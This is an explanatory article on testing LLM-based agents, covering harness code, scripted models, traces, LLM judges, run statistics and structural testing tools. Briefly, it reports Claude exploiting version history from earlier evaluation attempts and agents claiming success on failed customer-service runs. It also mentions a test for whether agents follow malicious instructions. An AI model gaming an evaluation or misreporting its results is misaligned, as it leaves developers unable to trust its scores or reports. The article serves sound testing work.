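# Testing tools for LLM-based agents: scoring runs from the outside and testing the parts inside

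## What is inside an agent, and what it means to test it

An LLM-based agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly chooses actions, such as searching a database or sending an email, until a task ends. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and diagnose faults in cloud services. Developers can test an agent in two ways. They can give the whole agent a task and judge the result, much as a user would. They can also test its parts, and the connections between them, one at a time, as programmers have done with ordinary software for decades.

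Many companies and open-source projects now offer tools for testing agents. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues surveyed some of them in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) and concluded that, with one partial exception, the tools supported only scoring runs from the outside. Whether that was right, and whether it still holds at the end of 2026, depends a good deal on what counts as a part of an agent and as a test of one.

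### The agent loop

One routine job of a driver-assistance prototype at BMW is updating a customer's phone number. When a customer writes that her number has changed, the program assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, her message, and descriptions of the available tools, here one that looks up a customer and one that updates a record. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns a short structured text naming the lookup tool and its arguments. The program reads this request, runs the lookup and sends the result, which includes the customer's identifier, back to the model. The model then returns a request for the update tool with that identifier and the new number. The program runs the update and sends the result back to the model. Since no further tool call is needed, the model writes a sentence confirming the change, and the turn ends. AWS's *Build a Tool Use-Based Agent Loop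 with Amazon Bedrock*, a tutorial for the company's model-hosting service, describes the same cycle and adds a limit on the number of loops, after which the process stops without a resolution.

At no point does the model touch the customer database. As AWS's *Use a tool to complete an Amazon Bedrock model response* explains, the model decides when it needs a tool, and the developer's application runs it (or, in one mode, Bedrock does). Engineers call the ordinary code around the model the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. It builds prompts, parses outputs, runs tools and keeps state. It can be very large: Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, put the harness of OpenClaw, a popular general-purpose agent, at more than 196,000 lines. (An "evaluation harness" is something else, the infrastructure that runs and grades tests.)

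A few lines of Python, condensed from an example by Xiong and colleagues, show where harness and model meet:

```python
for call in message.tool_calls or []:
    tool = TOOL_REGISTRY[call.function.name]
    args = json.loads(call.function.arguments)
    results.append(tool(**args))
```

For each tool the model has requested, the loop finds the tool by name, converts the arguments from text into data, and runs the tool. Every step can fail. If the model names a tool that does not exist, the second line raises an error. If the arguments are not valid JSON, a common text format for structured data, the third line raises one. If the model misspells an argument's name, the tool will probably reject the call.

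Xiong and colleagues define LLM-dependent harness code as harness code whose data or control flow depends on what the model returned. This excludes code that prepares a session before the model has replied. The distinction is useful because a fault in LLM-dependent code may appear only when the model returns something awkward, and a developer who tests with a live model has to wait for that to happen.

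If the customer's number is still wrong the next day, the customer can't tell which part of the agent failed. The model may have miscopied a digit, the harness may have lost the identifier between the two tool calls, or the update tool may have reported success after the database refused the change.

### Black-box tests, structural tests and levels

A tester derives a black-box test from a program's specification, without considering how the program works inside, and checks the program's behaviour against that specification. A white-box test is based on the implementation. Its main aim is to cover the underlying structure to an acceptable level, according to *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the syllabus of ISTQB, an international body that certifies software testers. NIST, the US standards agency, lists "structural testing" as a synonym in its glossary entry *White Box Testing*,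 and Kohl and colleagues prefer that term.

Tests also differ in how much of the program they take in. ISTQB describes five levels, of which three matter most for agents:

- A unit test checks one component in isolation. For the phone number, it might call the update tool directly with an identifier and a number, then look at the stored record. No model takes part.
- An integration test checks how two or more components work together, for instance whether the harness turns the model's request into the right call to the update tool.
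- An acceptance test checks whether the complete system meets the needs of its users, ideally with those users doing the testing.

People who write about agents use "acceptance testing" more loosely. Developers usually run the agent on a stored set of tasks and grade the results without involving customers, which ISTQB would mostly call "system testing", the level just below acceptance. Kohl and colleagues count any evaluation of the whole agent from the user's point of view as acceptance-level. Their survey relies on that usage, so it is the one to keep in mind.

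The syllabus also says that testers can use black-box and white-box testing at every level, so the two ways of testing an agent are not cleanly separate. A unit test of the update tool can be a black-box test, and a run of the complete agent with its real model becomes partly white-box when the test checks which tools the agent called. The phone-number test that Kohl and colleagues print is mixed in this way, because it runs the agent with its real model and then checks that both tool calls took place. Several of the products in the survey are hard to judge because they offer such checks, which do more than score the final answer but do not isolate any component.

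### Scripted models, assertions and traces

Most automated tests have three parts, which *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes as arrange, act, assert. The test sets up the conditions (a customer record with the old phone number), runs the code, and compares the result with what the developer expected. The comparison is an assertion, a check in code that fails the test when an expected condition does not hold. An assertion always returns the same verdict for the same result, but an LLM judge, a language model that grades an agent's output or steps, may not.

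Arranging the conditions is harder when a model takes part, because the same prompt can produce different responses on different runs. Developers usually solve this by replacing the model with a scripted one, which has the same interface but returns responses chosen in advance by the test's author. Programmers have long replaced databases and remote services in the same way. The programmer Martin Fowler, quoted in Ned Batchelder's *XUnit patterns* (2007), distinguishes a stub, which supplies canned answers, from a mock, which is also programmed with the calls it should receive. By these definitions a scripted model is a stub, but most writers on agents call it a "mock". A developer can script it to request the update tool with a misspelled argument, then check how the harness handles the error. A scripted model also responds immediately and costs nothing to use, whereas providers charge for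 a hosted model by the token, a fragment of text.

A test needs a record of what happened inside the agent before it can check any of it. Many tools build this record on OpenTelemetry, an open-source framework for recording what software does. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* describes the basic unit, the span, which records one operation's name, start and end times, and any further details as attributes. Spans that belong together share a trace identifier. Each span except the first, called the root, also holds its parent's identifier, which links the spans into a tree called a trace.

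The phone-number request would produce a root span for the turn with five child spans: a model call, the lookup, a second model call, the update, and a third model call for the confirmation. The ordered actions make up the agent's trajectory. A test can now assert that the update tool ran and that its input contained the new number, if the test's author knows the name of the attribute where the tool stores that input.

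### The test pyramid

Unit tests without a model are fast and cheap enough to run in large numbers after every change. A run of the whole agent takes longer, costs money and may give a different result next time. Software engineers have a rule of thumb for dividing their effort between such tests, the test automation pyramid, which Mike Cohn described in his 2009 book *Succeeding with Agile*. Cohn put many unit tests at the base, fewer "service" tests in the middle and a few tests through the user interface at the top. A common later version has unit, integration and end-to-end tests. Kohl and colleagues apply the pyramid to agents, with tests of single components at the bottom, tests of interactions between components using a scripted model in the middle, and tests of the complete agent in its real surroundings at the top. Each layer runs only if the one below has passed, so a broken update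 tool stops the process before anyone pays for a full run.

Martin Fowler's *Test Pyramid* (2012) notes in a footnote that the rule assumes broad tests are slow, expensive and brittle, and that lower-level tests are unnecessary where broad tests are fast, reliable and easy to modify. Live runs of agents mostly fit the assumption. The unit tests at the bottom of the pyramid can in principle reach any piece of logic in ordinary software, but in an agent the model decides whether to update the record, and no unit test of the harness covers that decision. The pyramid is therefore a reasonable guide to testing the harness, but it gives little help in deciding how many live runs the model needs.

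Fowler also advises that when a high-level test exposes a bug, developers should reproduce it in a unit test before fixing it. For an agent, this would mean copying the problematic response from the trace into a scripted model, which works only if the fault was in the harness.

### Evaluation and testing

Writers on agents often use "evaluation" and "testing" interchangeably. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, for example, defines an evaluation as a test that gives an AI system an input and applies grading logic to its output. Hasan and colleagues separate the two. In their account, evaluation assesses an agent's behaviour and performance, including its factual accuracy, bias and safety. Testing verifies that a system behaves as its developers intended and continues to do so as the code changes, and it exposes newly introduced faults. An evaluation typically produces a rate,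 such as the share of tasks solved, while a test produces a pass or a fail. In practice the two overlap, as in the "regression evals" that Anthropic recommends keeping, on which the agent should succeed nearly every time.

More importantly, the two approaches can detect different things. Anthropic points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model working together, so a falling score shows that something got worse but not where. A rising or steady score can also hide gaps in testing because, as Xiong and colleagues observe, benchmarks mostly measure success on whole tasks and not how thoroughly those tasks exercise the harness. An agent could solve every task in a benchmark without ever running the code that handles malformed tool requests. Ordinary software testing has two measures of how thoroughly tests exercise code. Coverage is the share of code lines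 or branches that a test suite executes, and the mutation score is the share of deliberately injected faults that the suite detects.

Structural tests cannot reveal that a feature is missing, because there is no code for them to cover. If they use a scripted model, they also don't test the real model's behavior. Donheiser (2026), in *Behavioral testing for AI agents*, an article for Red Hat's developer site, imagines an update after which an agent runs a web search every time someone says hello. All the unit tests pass because they replace the model and test only the scaffolding.

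Hasan and colleagues give a similar hypothetical example, a home assistant that used to turn on the lights when someone said it was too dark to read. One day it starts asking whether it should, because the provider has updated the model without notice, though the developer's code hasn't changed. A test with a scripted model would still pass, because the scripted model would keep returning the old response. Donheiser's objection is correct and is a reason to run live evaluations as well, but the harness still needs tests.

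### The survey and its verdict

Kohl and colleagues sorted thirteen products into three groups.

| Group | Products named | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Public cloud providers | Amazon Bedrock Evaluations, Google Cloud GenAI evaluation service, Microsoft Azure AI Foundry | Evaluate agents at the acceptance level; do not "(yet)" support structural testing |
| Commercial software | DeepEval, Langfuse, LangSmith, Phoenix, Weights & Biases, Opik | Track the agent's internal behaviour, but offer no testing deeper than acceptance level; Opik has unit tests based on pytest, with a focus on the LLM pipeline |
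| Free-to-use software | Amazon Strands Agents, Microsoft AutoGen, MLflow, Ragas | Offer traces, but do not "(yet)" support testing deeper than acceptance level |

Opik is the partial exception. Its unit tests are built on pytest, a widely used program for running tests in Python. The authors added that tools that record traces are not standardized and share only basic conventions for structuring and naming them.

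This is thin evidence for such a broad verdict. The paper calls its survey "non-exhaustive". It gives each group a few sentences, cites no documentation for any of the thirteen products, and does not explain what a product had to offer to count as supporting structural testing. It also misnames Arize's Phoenix as "Phoenix Arise". The best clue to when the authors looked at the tools is the access date on the web pages cited for other subjects, 14 November 2025. Such products change quickly, and the word "yet" in two of the three verdicts suggests that the authors expected them to.

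Eight of the twelve authors work at BMW and four at AWS, which sells Bedrock Evaluations and developed Strands Agents. The paper's purpose is a likelier source of bias than favouritism towards AWS, since the verdict goes against AWS's products as much as anyone else's. The paper presents its own open-source method of structural testing, built on scripted models and assertions about traces, and the case for that method is stronger if existing tools don't offer structural testing. In a June 2026 conference talk, *Automated Structural/ White-Box Testing of LLM-Based Agents*, Kohl repeated the general claim in slightly softer form, saying that current approaches "largely" focus on acceptance-level evaluation.

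### Four questions for a tool

"Structural testing" is too broad a phrase to check against a product's documentation. It helps to break it into four questions.

1. Can a test replace the model with fixed responses? If not, any test of LLM-dependent harness code is at the mercy of what the model happens to return.
2. Can a test run one component alone, such as the tool that updates the customer's record, without starting the rest of the agent?
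3. Can a test assert deterministically on the recorded steps? In the example, code would check that the update tool received the new number, with no LLM judge involved.
4. Does the tool report which code or paths the tests exercised? A hundred passing tests mean little for error handling that none of them reached.

A product may do only some of these. One that offers only the third lets developers look more closely at live runs, but they still cannot trigger a rare model response on purpose.

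For each question, "support" means a documented feature of the tool, because otherwise the answer would nearly always be yes. Any Python project can use pytest with a mocking library, and Fowler's *Mocks Aren't Stubs* (2007) reported that most language environments had frameworks for creating mock objects. Similarly, Xiong and colleagues measured coverage in ten agents with general-purpose packages for Python and TypeScript. A team whose tool has none of the four features can still test its agent structurally, but it will have to write the scripted model itself, keep it in step with the real model's response format, and work out how to find the relevant steps in the trace.

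## Scoring a live run: the final result and the recorded steps

An acceptance-level evaluation of the BMW agent would give it a list of tasks, such as changing a customer's phone number, and report a score such as "47 of 50 passed". How informative that score is depends on the tasks, the grading and the number of runs.

### From a task to a verdict

The developer starts by writing the test set. Anthropic recommends 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, each clear enough that two experts would independently reach the same verdict on an attempt. Some tasks should check that the agent doesn't take an action when it isn't needed. If a test set only checks that an agent searches the web when it should, an agent that searches for everything will score perfectly.

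Software then runs the agent on each task with its real model. Every attempt needs a clean environment, because anything left over from an earlier attempt can affect the result. In some internal evaluations, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by examining the version history from previous attempts.

The most dependable way to grade an attempt is an exact check in code. For the phone number, the code can compare the number in the customer database with the one the customer gave. Anthropic calls the final state of the environment the outcome and distinguishes it from the transcript, in which the agent may report a change that never happened. Exact checks can still be wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce published research, partly because a grader rejected 96.12 when the reference answer was 96.124991…. After corrections to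 the benchmark, and with a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%.

When the result is free text, some evaluations compare it with a reference answer by counting shared words. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* includes a version of ROUGE-L, which uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Suppose the reference is "Your phone number is now 555 0142" and the agent replies "Your phone number is now 555 0124". Six of the seven words match, so the reply scores 0.86 despite giving the wrong number. The reply "Done, I've changed it" would score zero. Similarity measures therefore work poorly for agents when success depends on a single fact.

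An LLM judge handles varied wording better. Its prompt contains the task, the agent's reply, often the transcript, and a rubric that defines success. The judge returns a score or a verdict, usually with a reason. Anthropic advises developers to compare judges regularly with human experts, to grade each quality in a separate call, and to let the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information.

Finally, the developer has to decide which scores count as a pass. A run may have to satisfy every grader, or its weighted total may have to reach a threshold. For example, a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund might earn two thirds of the marks, which passes at a threshold of 0.6 and fails at 0.7. The test set as a whole also has a threshold, such as 90% of runs passing.

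### How reliable LLM judges are

The best LLM judges agree with human labels on whole runs about as often as human annotators agree with each other. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 runs of agents that operate phone apps and had human annotators label each run a success or a failure. They tried six judging methods with five models, and accuracy ranged from 76% to 91% across the combinations. Pairs of annotators agreed 88% of the time before discussing their differences. Elaborate methods were little better than a simple prompt with a sample of screenshots. Wang and colleagues warn, however, that a judge that misclassifies even 10–15% of runs can substantially change the ranking of agents.

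Judges also tend to underestimate how often agents succeed. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested text-generating judges on 292 runs of web agents, of which 32% had succeeded. When the judges called a run a success, they were right 77–89% of the time (precision), but they identified only 35–65% of the real successes (recall). A judge with 80% precision and 50% recall would report a success rate of 20% for these agents. The same judges detected looping well, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 84–90%, but detected unintended side effects poorly, with F1 scores of 27–34%. Only 19 runs had side effects, so the lower range is imprecise, but the difference is plausible because a loop is obvious from a list of actions and an unwanted change may not be.

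Narrower questions seem to help judges. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents that adapt to their users, gives its judge a rubric of specific criteria. On 100 runs, each checked by one person, the judge and the person agreed on 95.7% of the criteria.

Runs in which the agent fails but claims success are much harder to score. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 customer-service runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark that checks the final state of a database. The agent claimed success in 616 of the 1,730 failed runs. Advani used five models as judges, each with several prompts, to tell a sample of these false successes from real ones. The judges were measured by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and no judge exceeded 0.65, even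 with the full task specification. A simple classifier based on words and word pairs reached about 0.83 on tasks outside its training data.

Advani attributes the failure to the judges' tendency to rate a run as complete if its last message sounded confident, regardless of what had happened in the run. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. An evaluation that can query the database doesn't need a judge model to decide whether a run is complete.

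### Why one run is not enough

An agent's score would vary from run to run even with a perfect grader. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office work in business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another, though both runs started from the same state.

Suppose the phone-number agent passes with probability 0.9 and its runs are independent. The probability that eight runs all pass is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. The probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.1⁸, or almost exactly 1. Engineers call the chance that all *k* runs pass "pass^k" and the chance that at least one does "pass@k". Pass@k may be the right measure for a coding tool that can try several solutions and keep one that works, while pass^k suits a company whose customers each get one attempt.

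Comparing two agents takes many more runs than most people would guess. Suppose one passes 90% of the time and the other 80%. A developer who accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference between equally good agents, and wants an 80% chance of detecting this one, needs the following number of runs of each:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 196

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. About 17 runs of each are enough to tell 90% from 50%, but telling 90% from 85% takes nearly 700.

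An unreliable judge increases the number of runs needed. If it fails one in ten successful runs and passes one in ten failed runs, the 90% agent appears to pass 82% of the time and the 80% agent 74%. The gap shrinks from ten points to eight and the results become noisier, so the same formula now gives about 420 runs of each agent.

Published comparisons often rest on far fewer runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites work by Bjarnason and colleagues on 60,000 runs of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single attempt at each task they counted, so the gains of two or three points that developers commonly announce could be chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a two-point gain takes about nine passes through a whole benchmark for each agent, and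 detecting a one-point gain takes 36. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that, on a single task, detecting the effect of a model upgrade takes about 21 runs of each version, and telling coding agents apart takes between 39 and 113 runs of each agent.

### AgentAssay: stopping when the evidence is clear

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that one complex run with a leading model costs $5 to $15. At 100 runs for each of 50 scenarios, checking each new version would cost $25,000 to $75,000. The AgentAssay software, an open-source Python package with a pytest plugin, is designed to reach a sound verdict with fewer runs.

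Its verdict can be pass, fail or inconclusive. The software computes a confidence interval, a range that plausibly contains the agent's true pass rate, and compares it with the rate the developer requires. If the developer requires 85%, then 45 passes in 50 runs are inconclusive, because the interval is roughly 79% to 96% and includes 85%. A result of 90 passes in 100 runs is also inconclusive. With 180 passes in 200 runs, the lower end of the interval is above 85%, so the agent passes.

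To reduce the number of runs, AgentAssay can use the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The test updates a tally of the evidence after every run and stops when the tally reaches either of two limits. For example, it can be used to decide whether an agent still passes 90% of the time or has dropped to 80%.

- Each pass is slightly more likely from a 90% agent, and changes the tally by ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.12.
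- Each failure is twice as likely from an 80% agent, and changes it by ln(0.2/0.1), or +0.69.
- With a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the drop, the agent passes at −2.25 and fails at +2.89.

The test can end with a pass after 20 straight passes or a fail after five straight failures. Mixed results take longer, since one failure cancels about six passes. Wald's formulas give an average of about 54 runs whether the true pass rate is 90% or 80%. Bhardwaj's worked example gives 52 and 34, respectively, but the 34 doesn't follow from the formula. A test with a fixed number of runs would need about 100. Both tests need fewer runs than the 200 above because they compare one agent with a fixed standard, not with another agent whose rate is also uncertain.

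In Bhardwaj's experiments, the sequential test stopped after 22 runs instead of 100, a reduction of 77.6%. Every run passed, so the tally moved by the same amount each time and the test always stopped at 22. The experiments show how quickly the test clears an agent that never fails, but not how quickly or reliably it detects a regression, because Bhardwaj had not yet injected any. The runs were also very short, averaging between 106 and 561 tokens depending on the model.

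AgentAssay can reduce each trace to a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers that describe things like tool use, length and cost, and then test whether the fingerprints have shifted. Bhardwaj reports that this detected behavioural changes 86% of the time where pass/fail testing detected none. Without a known change to look for, it is hard to tell whether these were regressions, harmless drift or false alarms. The paper's headline saving of 100% comes from analysing stored traces without running the agent. Bhardwaj acknowledges that traces of an old version cannot show whether a new one has become worse.

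### Coverage and mutation without source code

AgentAssay also adapts coverage and the mutation score, the two measures of how thoroughly tests exercise ordinary code. Its coverage has five parts:

- Tool coverage is the share of the agent's tools that ran at least once. Tests that trigger three of ten tools score 0.3.
- Path coverage is the number of distinct sequences of actions that occurred, divided by an estimate of how many are possible.
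- State coverage rises towards 1 as the tests reach more distinct situations.
- Boundary coverage is the share of extreme parameter values, such as zero or an empty list, that the tools received.
- Model coverage is the share of supported models that the tests used.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the five scores, so it is zero if any of them is zero. None of the five counts lines or branches of harness code.

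The estimate of possible paths comes from ecology, where researchers use it to guess how many species they have not yet seen. It adds *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) to the number of distinct paths, where *f*₁ is the number of paths that occurred once and *f*₂ the number that occurred twice. If tests produce 12 paths, of which six occurred once and three twice, the estimate is 12 + 36/6 = 18 and the coverage is 12/18, or 0.67. One more test that finds a new path raises the estimate to about 21.2 and lowers the coverage to 0.61. Bhardwaj notes that coverage can fall this way, so a small drop isn't necessarily a problem.

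For mutation testing, AgentAssay changes the agent's configuration. It can replace a word in the prompt with a synonym, drop an instruction, remove a tool, swap the model or cut off part of the context. Outputs vary even without these changes, so a different answer alone doesn't count as detecting a mutant. The tests detect, or "kill", a mutant only if the verdict changes, the pass rate differs significantly, or the distribution of outputs shifts.

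A low mutation score is harder to interpret for agents than for ordinary software. A robust agent should behave the same after a synonym replaces a word in its prompt, so a surviving mutant may be a sign of robustness. AgentAssay excludes mutants that appear equivalent to the original, and in practice it presumes equivalence when repeated runs show no significant difference. A mutant could therefore be excluded from the count because the test suite was too weak to detect it.

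### Comparing the recorded steps with the expected ones

Step-level scoring grades the tool calls themselves. The developer writes down the expected trajectory, and code compares it with the recorded one. Google Cloud defines five measures:

- Exact match is 1 if the agent made the expected calls in the expected order and no others, and otherwise 0.
- In-order match is 1 if the run contains all the expected calls in the expected order, with or without extra calls.
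- Any-order match is 1 if the run contains all the expected calls in any order, again with or without extras.
- Precision is the share of the agent's calls that appear in the expected trajectory.
- Recall is the share of the expected calls that the agent made.

For the phone number, the expected trajectory is `get_customer`, then `update_customer`. Suppose the agent also searches the documentation in between. Two of its three calls are on the expected list, so precision is 2/3. It made both expected calls, so recall is 1. The table compares this run with two others.

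| Measure | `get_customer`, `search_docs`, `update_customer` | `update_customer`, `get_customer` | `get_customer` only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In-order match | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Any-order match | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Precision | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Precision alone is a poor guide, since the run that never updates the record scores higher than the one with a harmless search. The scores also depend on what counts as the same call. Google Cloud's expected trajectories include each tool's input as well as its name. If the agent in the first column sent the wrong phone number, comparing only the names would still give the scores shown. If the inputs were compared too, only the lookup would match, so all three match scores would be 0, precision would be 0.33, and recall would be 0.5.

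ADK, Google's kit for building agents, offers the same three kinds of match and recommends them for regression tests and for workflows that require certain calls in a certain order. But Anthropic found that checking for a particular sequence of calls was "too rigid", because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's author didn't expect. It often prefers to grade the result.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) provides evidence for both sides. It uses a simulated support desk where the refund tool pays out even if the agent has not checked that the customer is eligible. Mohammadi made 300 faulty runs from 100 correct ones, each with a single fault. In 200 of the faulty runs, the final reply was identical to the one in the correct run, so no grader that reads only the reply could tell the two runs apart.

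Given only the request and the reply, a judge based on a 14-billion-parameter model could not tell runs with hidden faults from correct ones. It flagged between 34% and 76% of each kind of hidden fault, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. When Mohammadi gave the same model the full list of steps and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 hidden faults and none of the 100 correct runs. It was much worse at checking the reply, and caught only 18% of the runs in which the agent had added an invented promise. An 8-billion-parameter model flagged every correct run.

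In the same experiment, Mohammadi wrote a rule that required certain tools in a fixed order. The rule flagged all 50 runs in which the agent had called the wrong tool and none of the scripted correct runs. But when a real agent handled the requests, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the main checker had accepted. An order check makes sense when the order is itself a requirement, as with checking eligibility before paying a refund. Otherwise, any-order match or recall is usually safer.

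### LLM judges of tool choice and arguments

A developer who cannot list the expected calls in advance can ask an LLM judge whether the agent chose tools correctly. *From Text to Voice* (2026) includes a very simple prompt for this, which gives the judge the conversation, the available tools and the agent's response, and asks for a 1 if the agent picked the right tool or correctly picked none, and a 0 otherwise.

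*Agent Seer* (2026) has a more detailed scheme. Its judge separately scores whether any tool was needed, whether the agent chose the right tools, whether it called them in a sensible order and whether the arguments were correct. The argument score averages six parts, including name, value, type and format, and some errors also lower the scores for other parts. For example, if the agent sends `phone_no` instead of `phone`, the judge must also give zero for value, type and format. These penalties are instructions in the judge's prompt, so the judge may not always apply them. Ordinary code can reliably check names, types and missing arguments against the tool's definition. The judge is more useful for deciding whether the value is what the customer asked for.

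*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such judges work. The researchers generated 3,808 requests with known correct tool calls and had five models respond to them. Six judges then scored each response for tool selection, arguments, order and coverage of the request. A program scored the same responses against the correct calls, and the researchers measured how closely each judge's scores matched the program's, with 100% meaning identical scores. On the vaguest requests, when the judges did not have the correct calls, agreement was between 77% and 82% for all six, and larger judge models did hardly better than smaller ones.

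Judging errors may not explain all of that gap, because a vague request can have several reasonable solutions, while the program accepts only one. Human annotators agreed with the program on 92.7% of individual scores in a sample of the hardest requests, which suggests that this effect is limited. A more serious limitation is that the program checks only the names of arguments, not their values, so a judge could match it perfectly and still miss a wrong phone number.

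Asking the judge to reason step by step changed the match by at most 0.3 percentage points, and changing the randomness of its output had a similarly small effect. A detailed rubric added up to 6.5 points with one pair of judge and agent model, but with another pair it helped less, and it lowered the match on hard requests. Showing the judge the correct calls lowered the match for two of the strongest models, by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Verma and colleagues suspect that these models stuck too closely to the calls they were shown.

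*BabelJudge* (2026) describes other errors a judge can make when comparing two runs. The judge may prefer the longer run regardless of merit, overlook a call to a nonexistent tool, or miss a wrong argument value.

### Red Hat's behavioral testing

Many of these problems disappear if code does the checking, even with a live model. In July 2026, Donheiser described such a method for Red Hat, called "behavioral testing". The developer writes "golden queries" in a text file, each with the tools the agent should call and some words its answer should contain. For "What is the return policy for electronics?", the agent should call the knowledge base and its answer should contain "return" and "days". For "Hello", it should call no tools. A test runner sends each query to the running agent over the web, compares the set of tools it called with the expected set, and searches the answer for the expected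 words. Other checks cover response times, leaks of personal data, and whether the agent follows malicious instructions.

The comparison is deterministic but crude. An answer that wrongly promises refunds for 300 days can still contain both "return" and "days", and a set of tool names doesn't include the arguments or the order of the calls. Red Hat lists separate scorers for arguments and order, and leaves the quality of reasoning to LLM judges.

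Because the agent may behave differently from run to run, the runner repeats each query, eight times by default, and requires a minimum success rate. At a threshold of 85%, a query passes with seven successes out of eight and fails with six. Red Hat calls this "pass@k", but it doesn't match the usual definition of either pass@k or pass^k.

Eight runs can catch a large drop in accuracy, but not a moderate one. If the test requires at least seven correct choices out of eight, an agent that chooses correctly 90% of the time will fail on about 19% of nights with nothing wrong, and an agent at 80% will pass half the time. Red Hat advises setting thresholds 5–10% below the target at first, and considers them too strict if tests fail with nothing wrong more than about 5% of the time. Requiring only six correct choices would cut the 90% agent's failures to 4%, but the 80% agent would then pass four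 times out of five.

Red Hat recommends running these tests nightly and warns that golden queries go out of date quickly while an agent's tools and prompts are still changing.

### Why step-level scoring is not unit testing

Step-level scoring can locate a fault that acceptance-level evaluation only detects. If the lookup returned the right customer identifier but the update tool received a different one, the update tool probably did not cause the fault. The recorded model response would show whether the model miscopied the identifier or the harness changed it afterwards.

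But the test still runs the whole agent. The update tool receives whatever the model and the harness pass to it, so a failed step may result from a fault several steps earlier. If the provider changes the model, the test can fail without any change to the developer's code. It can also fail because the agent found another valid route. A unit test of the update tool avoids these problems because the developer chooses its input.

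Live runs are also a slow way to reach rare cases. Suppose the model sends malformed arguments once in every 1,000 tool calls. Two hundred runs of the phone-number task involve about 400 calls, and the probability that none is malformed is 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or 0.67. A developer who pays for all 200 runs and scores every step therefore has about a two-in-three chance of never executing the code that handles the error.

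## Fixing the model's responses and asserting on the trace

A developer can script a model to send malformed arguments on the first call of the first run, so the error-handling code always runs. Kohl and colleagues build their structural testing method on scripted models and add assertions about the trace. Software engineers have used scripted stand-ins, traces and assertions for years, and the paper's contribution is to combine them for agents and try them on two agents at BMW.

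### The method

Each trace covers one turn, so a five-turn conversation produces five traces. All five have the same `ai.conversation.id` attribute, so a test or an engineer investigating a complaint can find them with one search.

The scripted model replaces the Converse API, which programs use to call models on Amazon Bedrock. Like a real model, it can return text, a request to run a tool, or both. The harness and tools run their usual code.

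The method's open-source implementation, AWS Labs' *Generative AI Toolkit*, has a class named `Expect` that saves developers from searching dozens of spans by hand in every test. `Expect` can check that the agent called a certain tool, compare the call's input and output with expected values, count the calls, or examine the agent's reply. The tests run in pytest, and a failed assertion stops the pipeline before it releases the new version.

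Kohl and colleagues suggest tests for most parts of an agent. A developer could test the memory by trying to read another user's data, and the knowledge base by sending it an empty query or checking that a newly added document turns up in the results. To test planning and memory together, the developer could restart the agent and see whether the conversation continues. Many of these tests need neither a trace nor a scripted model, because the component being tested behaves the same way every time.

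### Events in Munich, level by level

In the paper's main example, an agent receives the request "show me events in Munich next week" and should call a tool named `search_events` with the city and a date. At the bottom of the test pyramid, a unit test calls the tool directly and checks its results.

One level up, an integration test runs the agent with a scripted model. In the toolkit's notation it might look like this:

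```python
mock.add_output(tool_use_output=[{
    "name": "search_events",
    "input": {"city": "Munich", "date": "2026-12-07"}}])
mock.add_output(text_output=["There is a concert on Monday."])

traces = Case(["Show me events in Munich next week"]).run(agent)

Expect(traces).tool_invocations.to_include("search_events") \
    .with_input({"city": "Munich", "date": "2026-12-07"})
```

The harness sends the user's request to the stand-in and gets back the first prepared response, a request to call the tool. It runs the real `search_events`, calls the stand-in again with the result, and receives the sentence about the concert. The last two lines search the trace for the tool call.

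Kohl and colleagues say such a test can confirm that the agent called a specific tool with the correct parameters, but it confirms this only for the harness. The test's author wrote "Munich" and the date into the script, so the test shows that the harness found the right tool and passed on both arguments unchanged. It doesn't show that a real model would work out the right date from "next week", or that the search results reached the model, because the stand-in would return the sentence about the concert whatever the harness sent. To check that the results reached the model, the developer needs another assertion, on the input of the second model call.

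At the top level, the test sends the request as a JSON message over HTTPS to a chatbot running with its real model in a cloud container. This covers the model's choice of tool and date, as well as the network and the deployment. The test also takes more care to write, because "next week" means a different date every week.

### The driver-assistance agent

The phone-number test, which runs with the real model, also checks that the update tool received the right customer ID and the new number. It checks only the trace, so it would still pass if the update tool silently failed to change the database.

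A second test has a customer book an appointment for winter tyres. Reaching that point with a live model would be unreliable, because the conversation might take a different turn earlier on. The developers therefore scripted the beginning:

1. When the customer says hello, the scripted model introduces itself and asks for permission to diagnose the vehicle.
2. When the customer agrees, it requests the vehicle's status and the customer's data. The harness runs both tools.
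3. It then reports that everything is fine and asks whether it can help further.
4. The customer asks for winter tyres next Monday. From here on, a command named `add_real_response` lets the agent call the real model.

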